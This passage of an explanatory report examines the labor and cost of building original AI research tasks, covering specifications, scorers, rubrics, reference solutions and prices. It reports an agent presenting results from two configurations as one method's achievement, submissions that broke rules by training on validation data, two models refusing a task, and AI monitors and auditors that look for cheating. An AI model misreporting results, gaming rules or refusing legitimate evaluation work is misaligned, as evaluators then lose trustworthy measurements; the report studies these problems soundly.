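# The labor and cost of building original AI research and development tasks

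## What has to be built for one original task

An AI R&D task is a self-contained piece of machine learning research or engineering that comes with instructions, resources and a way to score the result. Evaluators at AI companies, universities and independent organizations use these tasks to find out how much of AI research an AI system can do. A run is one attempt by one system at one task, and a suite is a set of tasks whose results evaluators combine into a single measurement. Building the tasks requires people who could otherwise be doing AI research.

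Building a task takes even more labor when it must have no public solution. A model that saw a solution during training may simply reproduce it, and its score then reflects memory. *Desiderata*, part of a guide for task developers from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, gives the example of a Python interpreter. Python is open source and models have probably trained on its code, so it is better to ask for an interpreter for a new and obscure language. An original task is one that its builders wrote from scratch and that has no published solution.

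Some benchmarks avoid part of this work by starting from published research. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) takes a paper and its released code, deletes the paper's contribution, and keeps the deleted code as the human result that an AI agent has to beat. *ResearchGym* (2026) uses award-winning papers that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end) and treats each paper's solution as a soft upper bound. Both benchmarks start with a research problem that somebody has already solved well. But the solution is public, and a recent publication date protects the task only until developers train on newer data. The builder of an original task has to supply everything the paper would have supplied.

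### A specification, part by part

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents eight original tasks that test how well AI systems design experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but their appendix contains the full instructions for an unused task on multilingual data. They do not explain why they dropped it, and it may have a flaw that the others lack. Still, its instructions are an unusually complete list of what a builder must decide.

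The solver, human or machine, gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The solver picks 500 million of these tokens and decides their order. A fixed script then trains a model of about 33.5 million parameters on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts other text.

The builders first chose nine languages: German, Indonesian, Mandarin, Arabic, Basque, Japanese, Korean, Zulu and Turkish. They let the amount of text vary widely, from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin down to 12 million of Zulu, and this imbalance creates much of the problem. An equal split works out to about 55.6 million tokens per language, more than is available in Zulu or Basque, so the solver must either repeat text in those two or give part of their share to the other languages. The builders also left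 in cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages, because cleaning the text is part of the exercise. They then had to assemble the documents, sort them by language with software, count the tokens in each document and divide each language into 16 compressed files.

The builders also had to make two held-out sets, a validation set on which the solver can see its scores and a hidden test set that decides the result. Each contains about 750,000 tokens per language from FineWeb-2, a public collection of filtered web text. The builders had to compare these documents with each other and with the whole training pool and remove near-duplicates, because otherwise a solver could do well by finding copies of the test documents in the pool. Since FineWeb-2 is public and the solver has internet access, the test set stays secret only if nobody reveals which documents the builders sampled.

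The builders needed a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before they could count the tokens in the pools or set the limit of 500 million. They trained a new one, with a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, on a sample balanced across the languages. Their model is a smaller version of Qwen3-0.6B, an openly available language model with a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. At the smaller model's width of 384, a table for that many entries would take about 58 million parameters (151,936 × 384), more than the entire model has.

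Even the training script required a long series of choices. The model makes one pass through the first 500 million tokens, in the order the solver chose, using sequences of 512 tokens and a fixed random seed. Training stops at the limit, even in the middle of a document. The solver can change ten settings, including the learning rate and the batch size, and the builders had to choose a sensible default for each. They also had the script process each batch in pieces of 32 sequences so that no batch size exhausts the processor's memory.

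For the metric the builders chose the average negative log-likelihood per token. If p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a held-out token x given the text before it, and language l has N_l held-out tokens, then

score = (1/9) × Σ_l [ (1/N_l) × Σ_x −ln p(x) ]

and lower is better. The factor of 1/9 gives every language the same weight, so a gain in Zulu counts as much as an equal gain in Mandarin, for which the pool holds about 120 times as much text (arithmetic). A different weighting would have made a different research problem out of the same data. The specification also has to cover failure: a model that does not load, or that produces a non-finite loss on any language, scores infinity.

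The solver's budget is 40 hours on one H100, a data-center processor made by Nvidia. Only time in which the monitoring software reports activity on the processor counts, so time spent thinking while it is idle does not, and someone has to write the code that keeps count. The budget also limits the size of the model. One training run works out to about 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. An H100 can finish that in well under an hour, even at a small fraction of its peak speed. A solver can therefore try dozens of selections, whereas 40 hours might not be enough to try one with a model a hundred times larger.

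The last part to write is the rules. The solver may not change the training script or use the test set. All training text must come from the pool, and the solver may edit documents only by deleting lines, words or characters, tidying whitespace and changing the case of letters. Pretrained models may rank or classify documents, but they may not write, translate or paraphrase any text in the selection. Read literally, these rules let a solver delete characters from a long line until it spells out sentences that the document never contained. The ban on model-written text prevents this only when a pretrained model composes the sentences. Each rule also has to be enforced. A program can check whether a selected text could be produced from a pool document by deletions alone, but somebody has to read the solver's code to learn how it chose the deletions. In TasteVal, the scoring script does the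 checks that can be automated, and AI systems that supervise or carry out the experiments are responsible for the rest.

Other builders divide a task into similar parts. In *RLE-Bench* (2026), a set of 51 robot-learning tasks, each task consists of an instruction, a development environment, a budget, a contract for the form of the submission, a separate evaluation environment and a verifier. The printed multilingual task describes the last two but does not include them.

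### The costs in the order they fall due

Building a task starts with writing a specification. METR's *Specification* lists what it should contain: the purpose of the task, the environment, the prompt, an outline of the steps with the hard ones marked, an estimate of the time and money a human would need, and the scoring method. METR advised builders to submit this document for comment before writing any code, because a design error takes far less work to fix on paper. In the multilingual task, a late change to the list of languages would have required new pools, new held-out sets and a new tokenizer.

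Implementation turns the document into a working task, with data, scripts, installed software and barriers between the solver and the hidden files. Machine learning tasks are awkward to implement because they can need a graphics processor. METR's *Implementation* describes a second, networked machine for such tasks, but recommends avoiding it where possible because it makes a task slower to write and some evaluation platforms cannot support it.

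The third item is the scorer, along with the solutions used to calibrate it. A scorer is the code that turns a submission into a score. Where code cannot judge the work, the scorer is a rubric (a list or tree of weighted pass-or-fail requirements) together with the person or model that applies it. A naive baseline, which is a deliberately weak solution, marks the bottom of the scale. A reference solution, which is a strong solution made by the builders, marks a point higher up and shows that the task can be done. Jaffe and Sherburn instead use the best human attempt at each task as the upper anchor, which moves that part of the expense to a later stage.

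The task then goes through trial runs. According to METR's *Quality Assurance*, first versions often have bugs that spoil the test, such as a missing file that makes the task impossible or a loophole that lets the agent cheat. METR's remedy is to have someone skilled in the field, other than the task's author, attempt the task with the resources an AI agent would have. Jaffe and Sherburn also run AI agents on the task and review the runs for wrong scores and technical faults, and they have a human try to cheat before trying to solve the task honestly. They revise or discard the tasks that fail. Builders therefore pay for some tasks that never reach a suite, which raises the average cost of each usable task.

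Once the task works, evaluators can pay for human baselines, which are measured attempts by skilled people, called baseliners, under conditions like those the AI system faces. Some measurements depend on these baselines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which evaluators predict that an AI system will succeed half the time. Task length is the time baseliners take, although evaluators sometimes substitute an expert's estimate when they have no reliable timing.

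The evaluation runs come last.

### One-off and recurring costs

In principle, evaluators pay once per task for everything up to the human baselines, but they pay for evaluation runs again with every model. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon work, METR (2026) makes the same distinction between the fixed costs of implementation and the variable costs of running a benchmark, and describes both as in tension with realism and diversity. The note calls task construction and baselining "super expensive" and says that the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result.

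The recurring work takes staff time as well as computing time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for evaluating a new model. Staff set up access to the model, choose the software that gives it tools, and adjust that software on a small set of development tasks. If the tasks are private and the model is openly available, they must also find a hosting company that retains no data. They then launch six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. These would take a day in theory, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, several people review the runs that software or colleagues flagged as possible cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

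Builders can shift costs between creating a task and evaluating models on it. A rubric that a person applies by hand may be quicker to write than a reliable automatic scorer, but if grading each run takes an hour, six runs add six hours of labor for every model. Evaluators face the same choice when they want more statistical power, which is the probability that a suite detects a difference of a given size when it exists. They can add tasks, which is mostly a one-time cost, or add runs per task, which raises the cost of every evaluation.

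Tasks also tend to need more work after they are built. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it removed 15 old tasks and updated 53, about a third of those it kept (arithmetic). Forty of the updates changed a task's definition and 26 changed its estimate of human time, with 13 tasks in both groups (arithmetic). A leak is worse than a bug, because no repair can make a task original again once its solution is public. METR's *Introduction* to its guide therefore told builders to keep their files private and to avoid AI assistants whose makers might train on the conversation.

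Human baselines can also become outdated when evaluators change the AI tools used to produce them. In TasteVal, the baseliners directed an AI coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of writing their own code. The same assistant carries out experiments for the models under test. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different assistant could change the results. Evaluators who switch to a newer one must either accept an unequal comparison or pay people to attempt the tasks again.

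## Specifying and implementing the task

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and implementing each task in TasteVal. They built all eight tasks themselves, which works out to about 240 hours in total, or three 40-hour weeks per person. Both had done similar work before as co-authors of *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark of machine learning engineering, so a first-time builder would probably need longer.

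### Turning an idea into a specification

Every TasteVal task has to meet six criteria. The task must be original, and a solver must not be able to score well by copying a method from a similar problem. The best achievable score must be far above expert performance, so that the task can still rank models that do better than people. Yet an expert with one H100 must be able to get far past the naive baseline within 40 hours of processor time. The work has to resemble what frontier AI developers do, and the score has to be continuous instead of pass or fail. The sixth criterion, diversity, applies to the suite as a whole, so a task that meets the other five may still be unsuitable because it resembles another one.

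Many ideas fail at least one of these tests. Pretraining a large language model is realistic, but nobody can do it on one processor in 40 hours. Training an image classifier on a standard dataset fits the budget, but many solutions are already online and the best scores are close to the maximum. The multilingual task avoids these problems by combining a very small model with a new pool of text.

A builder can often fix a flawed task idea by changing what the solver works on or submits, and METR's guide gives several examples. If the solver has to train a classifier and submit its predictions for some test examples, an AI agent could skip the training and label the examples itself. METR would instead have the scoring code run the classifier on data that the agent cannot see. If the task is to improve the agent's own scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools), every agent faces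 a different task, so METR would give all of them the same second agent to improve. These changes add work because the classifier task now needs a hidden dataset and code that can load whatever a solver submits, and the scaffolding task needs a second agent that works.

The builder also has to decide how much to tell the solver about scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four of their tasks by removing the validation data and rewriting the instructions so that the solver knew a hidden score existed but not how the scoring code calculated it. Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. It fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, but a difference of that size would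 matter more than most other choices in a specification. Jaffe and Sherburn also had to avoid hiding so much that success became a matter of luck.

### Building and reviewing the task

Jaffe and Sherburn check the written specification against their criteria before they implement anything. They then do trial runs with AI agents, partly to find out whether current models already score close to the limit. The human attempt comes last. A revised task must pass the same review again. Rejecting a specification might waste a few hours, but a fatal flaw found only in the human attempt wastes nearly all of the work.

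Some of the implementation work is writing code that the solver never sees. METR required automated tests for every task. A typical test recreates the files that a human tester had at the end of an attempt, submits them, and checks that they receive the expected score. The builder also has to prevent the solver from seeing the answers, usually by storing them in files that only the administrator account can read. If the solver needs to interact with a hidden program, the builder can run it as a local server, which answers requests without exposing its code.

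The human attempt takes a second person's time. METR asked testers to time themselves, record their progress about every half hour, and stop the clock while a model was training. Testers of programming tasks also saved intermediate versions of their work, so that evaluators could later start an AI agent partway through. When a task was too long for a full attempt, METR accepted a shorter check. The tester read the instructions, explored the environment, described an approach, received hints or partial solutions, and estimated how long the whole task would take. The longest tasks therefore got the least thorough test, although METR most wanted tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, including some that would take more than 20.

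### What the 30 hours leave out

Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate refers to the hours spent on "each task", which most naturally means each of the eight in the finished suite. The labor on discarded tasks then comes on top. If builders keep K tasks and discard D, after spending an average of h hours on each discarded one, then

hours per usable task = 30 + h × D / K

Jaffe and Sherburn seem to have implemented the multilingual task before dropping it, since they illustrate their method with an exchange in which an AI system trains a model on it. If that task took 30 hours, counting it raises the average for the eight tasks they kept from 30 to 33.75 hours. If they had discarded one task for every task they kept, each halfway through the work on it, the average would be 45 hours. These are hypothetical calculations, but a builder who budgets 30 hours per usable task assumes that no task will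 be discarded.

Shared software is probably missing from the average too. In TasteVal, two AI monitors check the messages between the model under test and the AI coder that carries out its experiments, one in each direction. Another AI system answers questions about the coder's progress, and an auditor looks for cheating after each run. Jaffe and Sherburn had to set this up once for the whole suite. Every 80 hours of such work adds 10 hours per task in a suite of eight tasks, but one hour per task in a suite of 80.

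The figure is also for tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose because they are easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and no task requires the solver to coordinate with other agents in real time. Jaffe and Sherburn give their tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's list of 16 factors that make a task messy in the way real work is, compared with about 3.7 for METR's first time-horizon suite. But they add that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. Tasks with vaguer goals or slower feedback would presumably take longer to build and much longer to test.

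*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from another field, consists of 130 web-search tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture that meet a list of requirements. Creating the tasks and the scripts that judge the answers took at least 1,000 hours of human labor, which works out to about 7.7 hours per task, roughly a quarter of the TasteVal figure. One group proposed tasks, a second revised them, and a third tried to solve them. A task entered the benchmark only after at least two members of the third group had independently validated it.

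Much of the difference probably comes from the environment. Web-search tasks use the live internet, so nobody had to assemble a dataset or write a training script. The judging was harder, since an average script in *Mind2Web 2* works through a tree of 50 nodes, and the largest tree has 603. The builders wrote a shared toolkit for the scripts and had a language model draft them, and people then corrected them in two stages. For PaperBench, a benchmark on replicating AI research, experts wrote similar trees by hand. The 1,000 hours also cover validation by other people, which Jaffe and Sherburn's 30 hours may not, so the real gap could be wider than fourfold.

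### METR's bounty for outside builders

Evaluators can also pay other people to build tasks. In December 2023, METR announced a bounty for ideas, specifications and tested implementations of tasks for AI agents. It wanted tasks in several fields, including machine learning research, that would take a professional more than two hours. It first offered $200 for a good specification. For an implementation, it soon settled on a base price of three times the cost of having a person do the task. In METR's example, the person is an engineer who earns $100 an hour, so the base price is $300 for each hour the task takes them.

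METR later stated the rate directly as at least $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, with a bonus of up to 50% for especially good tasks. The table applies this to a short task and a long one, and calculates the builder's hourly earnings if either took 30 hours to build.

| Professional's time | Base payment | With full bonus | Base payment per hour of building |
|---|---|---|---|
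| 8 hours | $2,400 | $3,600 | $80 |
| 40 hours | $12,000 | $18,000 | $400 |

For the same 30 hours of labor, the builder of the long task would earn five times as much. METR paid by length because it reasoned that difficult tasks take more effort to develop and give more information about an agent. That is plausible in general, but a task that takes a professional a week can be specified in a short request, and one that takes a day may need months of data collection to build.

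The builder also had to share the payment with the person who tested the task. Suppose both value their time at $100 an hour, the task takes a professional L hours, and the builder needs B hours. The tester works for L hours, so the bounty covers everyone's time if

300 × L ≥ 100 × (B + L), which means L ≥ B / 2

If building can take at most two hours per hour of task length, a task that takes 30 hours to build must be at least 15 hours long. An 8-hour task allows only 16 hours of building, about half of what Jaffe and Sherburn needed, while a 40-hour task allows 80.

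METR did not count computing time when paying builders, and it could pay less for repeated steps or for steps that nobody had checked. The lower pay for repetition discouraged builders from padding a task. In AI R&D tasks, a solver may spend many hours waiting for models to train, and those hours earned the builder nothing, even though somebody had to write and debug the training script.

Builders also carried most of the risk. METR promised to pay only for good tasks, and it estimated a task's length at its own discretion, from a test run after the builder had done the work. An evaluator who builds in-house pays for every failure, whereas one who offers a bounty pays only to review failed submissions and leaves the rest of the loss to outside builders.

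METR reported paying out a total of more than $100,000. At the base rate, $100,000 buys about 333 hours of task length, or about 42 8-hour tasks or 8 40-hour tasks (our calculation). The payments do not cover the time METR's own staff spent reading proposals, answering questions and repeating test runs.

METR stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. Its announcement, *Pausing the Bounty*, calls the pause indefinite and gives no reason for it, but invites people who still want to build tasks to ask about paid contract work. A contract would let METR guide a task from the start instead of judging it at the end, though it is only a guess that this was the motive.

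### What AI companies pay

AI companies buy similar tasks in far larger numbers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build such tasks. The usual price was $200 to $2,000 per task. Prices around $20,000 were rare and mostly applied to especially complex software engineering. The usual range came from the founder of a company that sells tasks. Sellers have an interest in making high prices look normal, but a researcher at a smaller AI developer confirmed the range.

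An evaluator could not rely on these prices for original tasks, because sellers often supply the same task to several AI companies, which train on it and spoil it as a test. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive sales cost four to five times as much. If the usual range refers to non-exclusive sales, an exclusive task would cost between $800 and $10,000 (arithmetic). TasteVal's 30 hours come to $3,570 at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for their human experts' time (arithmetic). That is above the usual range and well within the estimated exclusive range.

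Training tasks also have a different target difficulty from evaluation tasks. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts. For an evaluation, a task that no current model can do may be the most valuable, because it will still be informative in a year. A skilled person has to spend time proving that such a task is possible. Sellers of training tasks avoid much of that expense when the model's occasional successes show that a task can be done.

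Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that the prices of training tasks should rise. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks and would benefit from higher prices. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. They considered it a false economy to spend only $100 on a task that uses $2,400 of computing. In August 2025, they predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their argument depends on more expensive tasks being better. It also concerns what a task is worth to a buyer, not how many hours it takes to build.

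Job advertisements give a closer indication of the hours each task takes. In *Reinforcement Learning Environment Engineer*, Preference Model offered $15,800 to $24,000 a month to build machine learning and software engineering tasks at a rate of about one every 10 hours. For a 160-hour month, this works out to roughly $990 to $1,500 in wages per task, within Barber and Denain's usual range. In another advertisement, the company asked for a task every three to five hours once the builder had settled in. These are the employer's targets, and nobody has shown that builders meet them. The company supplies training tasks to AI developers, so its employees also build many tasks and can reuse much of their work from one to the next.

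Another obstacle for evaluators is that they need few tasks, while contracts can be large. One researcher told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. Even at $2,000 per task, $300,000 would buy 150 tasks, and TasteVal has eight. Environments can also be expensive. SemiAnalysis put the price of an imitation website at about $20,000, which is affordable when hundreds of tasks share the website, but a research task like the multilingual one needs its own data and scripts.

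Barber and Denain found that AI developers have been moving this work in-house. Developers save the seller's margin and keep their training priorities secret, and they already employ experts in AI research. An evaluation group with its own researchers has much the same reasons to build tasks itself, and keeping the tasks secret matters even more to it. A group without its own researchers would have to buy the expertise, and would still need somebody who can tell whether the delivered task is good. One founder described finding experts as fairly easy compared with managing them and controlling quality.

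### How estimates come out too low

The 30-hour figure is an estimate, and people estimating their own past work tend to remember the main job better than the interruptions and repairs. METR had its testers keep a timed log. Builders could do the same, with separate entries for design, code, review and revision, and could include time spent on tasks they later discard.

Revision is the easiest part to underestimate. A founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a task robust against models that exploit the scoring. Preference Model had a target of one task every three to five hours and also required edits within 24 hours of a customer's feedback, but it is unclear whether those edits count toward the target.

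Builders who skip work on a task tend to have to do it later, once the suite is in use. METR, for example, had to update about a third of the older tasks it kept. In TasteVal, two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. METR had warned in its guide that a task that looks dangerous may cause refusals, and had advised builders to look for a harmless task that needs the same skill. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. When they scored every model on the other seven tasks, the two models' results barely changed. Replacing the task would have meant building another one and paying experts to attempt it.

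Rules that a scoring script cannot check also postpone some labor until models are evaluated. The AI systems that enforce such rules in TasteVal do not stop every violation. Every task forbids training on the validation data, but the solver can see those data, and a third of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn ruled invalid had broken this rule. The AI auditor searches each finished run for violations, and a person then checks every case it flags. Each new model that Jaffe and Sherburn evaluate requires this work again.

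## Making the scorer and the reference solution

A builder can score submissions with a number or a rubric. A numeric scorer is cheap to run and applies the same standard to every submission, but it only suits problems whose results can be measured with one or a few numbers, such as the average log-likelihood in the multilingual task. A rubric can cover much more open-ended work, but it costs more to write and apply.

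### What a number leaves out

*ResearchGym* uses only numeric scorers, so its builders excluded theory, proofs and analysis, where judging success often takes an expert and is hard to do at scale. They also rejected a paper whose main results were speed and memory figures for one small Nvidia computer, because the figures would not have been comparable on the processor they used. They call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks, even from suitable papers, because each scorer has to follow the original evaluation closely.

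*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) uses rubrics for this reason. The benchmark, built at OpenAI, measures whether AI agents can replicate published machine learning papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues wanted to test many connected parts of research at once and argue that no scoring function could capture that scope. Jaffe and Sherburn both worked on PaperBench and later used numeric scorers for the narrower tasks in TasteVal.

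A good score can also come from invalid research. In one *ResearchGym* task, the agent has to find the right text for an image and the right image for a text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran one configuration that found the right text 79.0% of the time but the right image only 0.1% of the time. A second configuration had nearly the opposite result. The agent reported the two good figures as if one method had achieved both. The builders discovered this during verification and discarded the result. They had also made an auditing agent that searches logs and file changes for cheating, and tested it by planting known forms of cheating.

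### How a PaperBench rubric works

PaperBench contains 20 Spotlight and Oral papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent receives a paper and a list of clarifications. It has to write code that reproduces the experiments, without looking at the original code, and include a script that runs everything. Starace and colleagues run the script on a fresh machine to separate real results from numbers the agent merely wrote into a file. They grade the code and the results against a rubric that the agent never sees.

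Each rubric is a tree. The root stands for replicating the whole paper, the first branches usually stand for its main contributions, and each leaf is one requirement that a submission passes or fails. Every requirement has a weight for its importance relative to its neighbors. If the parts of a branch have scores s_i and weights w_i, the branch scores

S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

The same calculation continues up the tree, and the score at the root is the submission's result.

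Of the 8,316 leaves in PaperBench, 3,674 check whether the code correctly implements something, 4,076 check whether the script ran it, and 566 check whether the results match the paper (arithmetic). Although replication means matching the results, a rubric that graded only results would give almost no credit to an agent that wrote most of the code correctly and made one late mistake.

The rubrics average 416 leaves (calculated) but range from 69 to 1,963. The largest is for a paper on training physics-informed neural networks, and 1,815 of its leaves concern execution. A rubric's size therefore probably depends more on the number of experiments in the paper than on their difficulty.

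### The labor of writing rubrics

Writing the rubrics took more time than any other part of building PaperBench. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper, and colleagues reviewed it in several rounds. One of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often in several more rounds. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. They also wrote clarifications for the agent and, where necessary, separate notes for the grader.

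Making each rubric took several weeks, from the first reading of the paper to final approval, though much of that time was presumably spent waiting for replies. Starace and colleagues roughly estimate the labor at several full days of an expert's time per rubric, and at an average of "many tens of hours" for a rubric together with its clarifications. If the second estimate means 50 hours, the 20 rubrics took 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks for one person, which is about 7 minutes per leaf. Each rubric would then have taken longer than the 30 hours that Jaffe and Sherburn spent designing and implementing an entire task.

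Hiring more people might not have sped up the work much. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. They also depended on the papers' authors, and approached 42 to find 20 who would take part. They had already read and approved the papers of the other 22. They also prepared two more papers for development and kept a further set for internal use, which added to the total.

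These figures are evidence about the cost of scoring but not about the cost of devising an original task, because PaperBench's tasks replicate published papers. Other researchers had already chosen the problem, invented the method and obtained the results before anyone began writing a rubric.

Writing a rubric for an original task could save some labor, because the builder knows what the task is for and does not have to consult an outside author. In other respects the rubric would probably be harder to write. The builder cannot say which results a good submission should contain until somebody has produced some. A replication also follows a known method, but a solver of an open problem may find a good approach that the builder never considered, and the rubric has to give credit for it.

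### Replacing the human grader

In early trials, experts needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission. For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assume 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200, which looks low given those trials. They ran most models three times on each of the 20 papers. At that rate, grading the 60 submissions from each of these models by hand would take 720 hours and cost $72,000.

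They therefore built an automated judge, a language model that grades one leaf at a time. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the clarifications, the requirement, some of the preceding requirements, and the files most likely to be relevant. If the submission is too long, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It then explains its reasoning and passes or fails the leaf.

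Judging with OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66 per submission, or $3,960 for 60 (arithmetic). Most of the expense comes from repetition, because the judge rereads the paper for each leaf of the rubric. It reads about 50 million tokens per submission, or roughly 120,000 per leaf of an average rubric (arithmetic).

Testing the judge required human grades to compare it with. Starace and colleagues took partial replications of five papers, which they had made from scratch or by altering the original authors' code, and graded every leaf by hand. At 12 hours per submission, this would take 60 hours of expert labor (5 × 12), and it probably took more.

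They measure agreement with the human grades by the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of the leaves passed by the judge that the human also passed. Recall, R, is the share of the leaves passed by the human that the judge also passed. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it equals 1 when the judge and the human agree completely. If the submissions were poor, a judge that failed everything would agree with the human most of the time but have zero recall, and a judge that passed everything would have perfect recall but poor precision. Starace and colleagues averaged the results over the five papers.

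| Judge | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

The prices are from March 2025, and a newer model may perform better at a lower price. Evaluators can test it on the same human grades, so they pay for those only once. The more expensive models were not always better, and o1 scored 0.01 higher than o3-mini but cost more than 12 times as much.

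o3-mini agreed with the human on 83% of the leaves. In an average rubric, that leaves about 70 wrong decisions (arithmetic). Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel in the final score, so the score can be more accurate than the individual decisions. They do not cancel if the judge is consistently too lenient or too strict.

The judge was also least reliable on code, where the agents earned most of their credit. Its F1 was 0.94 on results and 0.82 on execution but only 0.72 on code, which Starace and colleagues consider acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main test, scored 35.4% on code requirements, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results.

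Five submissions are also a small sample for validating a judge that then grades hundreds. The comparison treats the human grades as correct, so it cannot show how often two experts would disagree. Starace and colleagues add that the judge's answers can vary from run to run, and they leave tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

A better judge could reduce the labor of writing rubrics as well as grading, because people could write fewer, broader requirements. In an early experiment, Starace and colleagues merged everything below the third level of one rubric and had the judge give each merged part a score between 0 and 1. Grading one submission this way cost a tenth as much and was only slightly less accurate, but the method did not work well enough in some other cases.

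### What a reference solution provides

If a task has no reference solution, it may be impossible without anyone noticing. *SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether AI agents can install and run code from little-known research repositories. For development, the team had GPT-4o write 604 tasks without solutions. They inspected 100 and judged 81 feasible. Most of the others lacked code or data, or made no sense; one required text generation from a model that can only classify. Even a perfect agent would fail about a fifth of the tasks in a set like this, and no one could tell from its score that the tasks were at fault.

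Without solutions, Bogin and colleagues also had no correct answers to compare with, so they checked whether the right script ran for at least 10 seconds without an error. On problems with known answers, this check agreed with the real accuracy measure in 69% of cases.

Writing a reference solution also reveals gaps in the instructions. For another 45 tasks, Bogin and colleagues hired experts to write solutions and report every decision the instructions had left open, such as a batch size with no default value. They then added these decisions to the tasks. Otherwise, two solvers who both did the work correctly would have obtained different numbers, and the scorer would have marked one of them wrong.

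In these tasks, the builders run the reference solution, record its output, and accept an agent's answer if it is within 0.01 of that output. In an open-ended task like the multilingual one, an agent can do better than the reference solution, so the reference solution's score marks a point on the scale.

Somebody has to do the task to produce a reference solution, so the solution costs about as much as a skilled attempt. The builder may be faster than an outsider because they already know the data and the likely mistakes. But a reference solution must also give the same result when run again on another machine, and a second person should check it. If the solution sets the top of a scoring scale, it has to be good as well as correct, and the builder may need several attempts to produce one.

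### What SUPER paid for solutions

Bogin and colleagues hired experts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, after screening them with a trial task that the team had already solved. The experts earned $30 to $40 an hour and had up to four hours per task, occasionally up to two more. Their 50 solutions cost $6,580. The team dropped five, mainly because some experiments would not run in the required software environment. Dividing the total by the 45 tasks kept gives about $146 per task. At the stated rates, $6,580 would pay for 165 to 219 hours, or roughly 3.3 to 4.4 hours for each of the 50 solutions.

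The price does not appear to cover the team's own work. The team chose the repositories, wrote the tasks, reviewed every solution, and repaired some themselves. They also reran each experiment several times to confirm the result was stable. They picked two to six pieces of each solution's output, such as a message that training had finished, that a scorer could use to give partial credit.

The tasks were also much smaller than most AI R&D tasks. Bogin and colleagues limited each to about 10 minutes of computing on an ordinary processor, sometimes by loading only the first 10 examples of a dataset. Solutions averaged 44 lines of code. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for expert time, a reference solution that took 40 hours would cost $4,760, about 33 times as much.

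However, one solution can serve several tasks. Bogin and colleagues made 152 smaller problems by removing parts of the 45 solutions and asking agents to fill the gaps. Dividing the payments by all 197 problems, including the original 45, gives about $33 each. Problems made from the same solution have much in common, so these 197 give less information than 197 separate tasks would.

### Borrowing solutions from published papers

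*ResearchGym* takes its reference solutions from its source papers, so the builders didn't have to write their own. They started with 1,387 papers, used GPT-5 to extract each paper's requirements, and filtered the papers down to 90. They then selected five by hand, plus three for development. From each paper's code they kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison, and removed the new method. To check that a task was feasible, they put the method back and ran it, and the results came close to the published ones.

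Building a task by removing the method from a published paper's code saves the most uncertain labor, finding a strong solution to an unsolved problem. It also saves much of the work on the scorer, because the evaluation already exists. The builders still had to remove the method without leaving clues. Its code was rarely in one place, and settings or file names could reveal it. AI agents did this cleaning badly, so two people compared their versions of each task and settled the differences by hand.

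The builders could not always make a clean separation. One paper presents an improvement on LoRA, a way of adapting a large model by training a small number of added parameters. The builders removed the improvement but kept ordinary LoRA because it was an important comparison. They later looked at more than 20 attempts at this task, and every one combined LoRA with some way of protecting important parameters. They suspect that the code visible to agents often influences which approach the agents take. The builder of an original task has to write the starting code and can choose what hints it contains.

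Borrowed work is not original, so the builders had to block 160 web addresses and limit searches to material from before October 2024. Two of the five papers had appeared as preprints that October, a month after GPT-5's training data ended. The original code for almost all of PaperBench's papers is also online. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden websites and disqualified 10 that had used them.

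Published results can also make awkward anchors. *ResearchGym* divides an agent's score by the reference score, so that 1 means equal to the paper. A builder with two anchors can instead calculate

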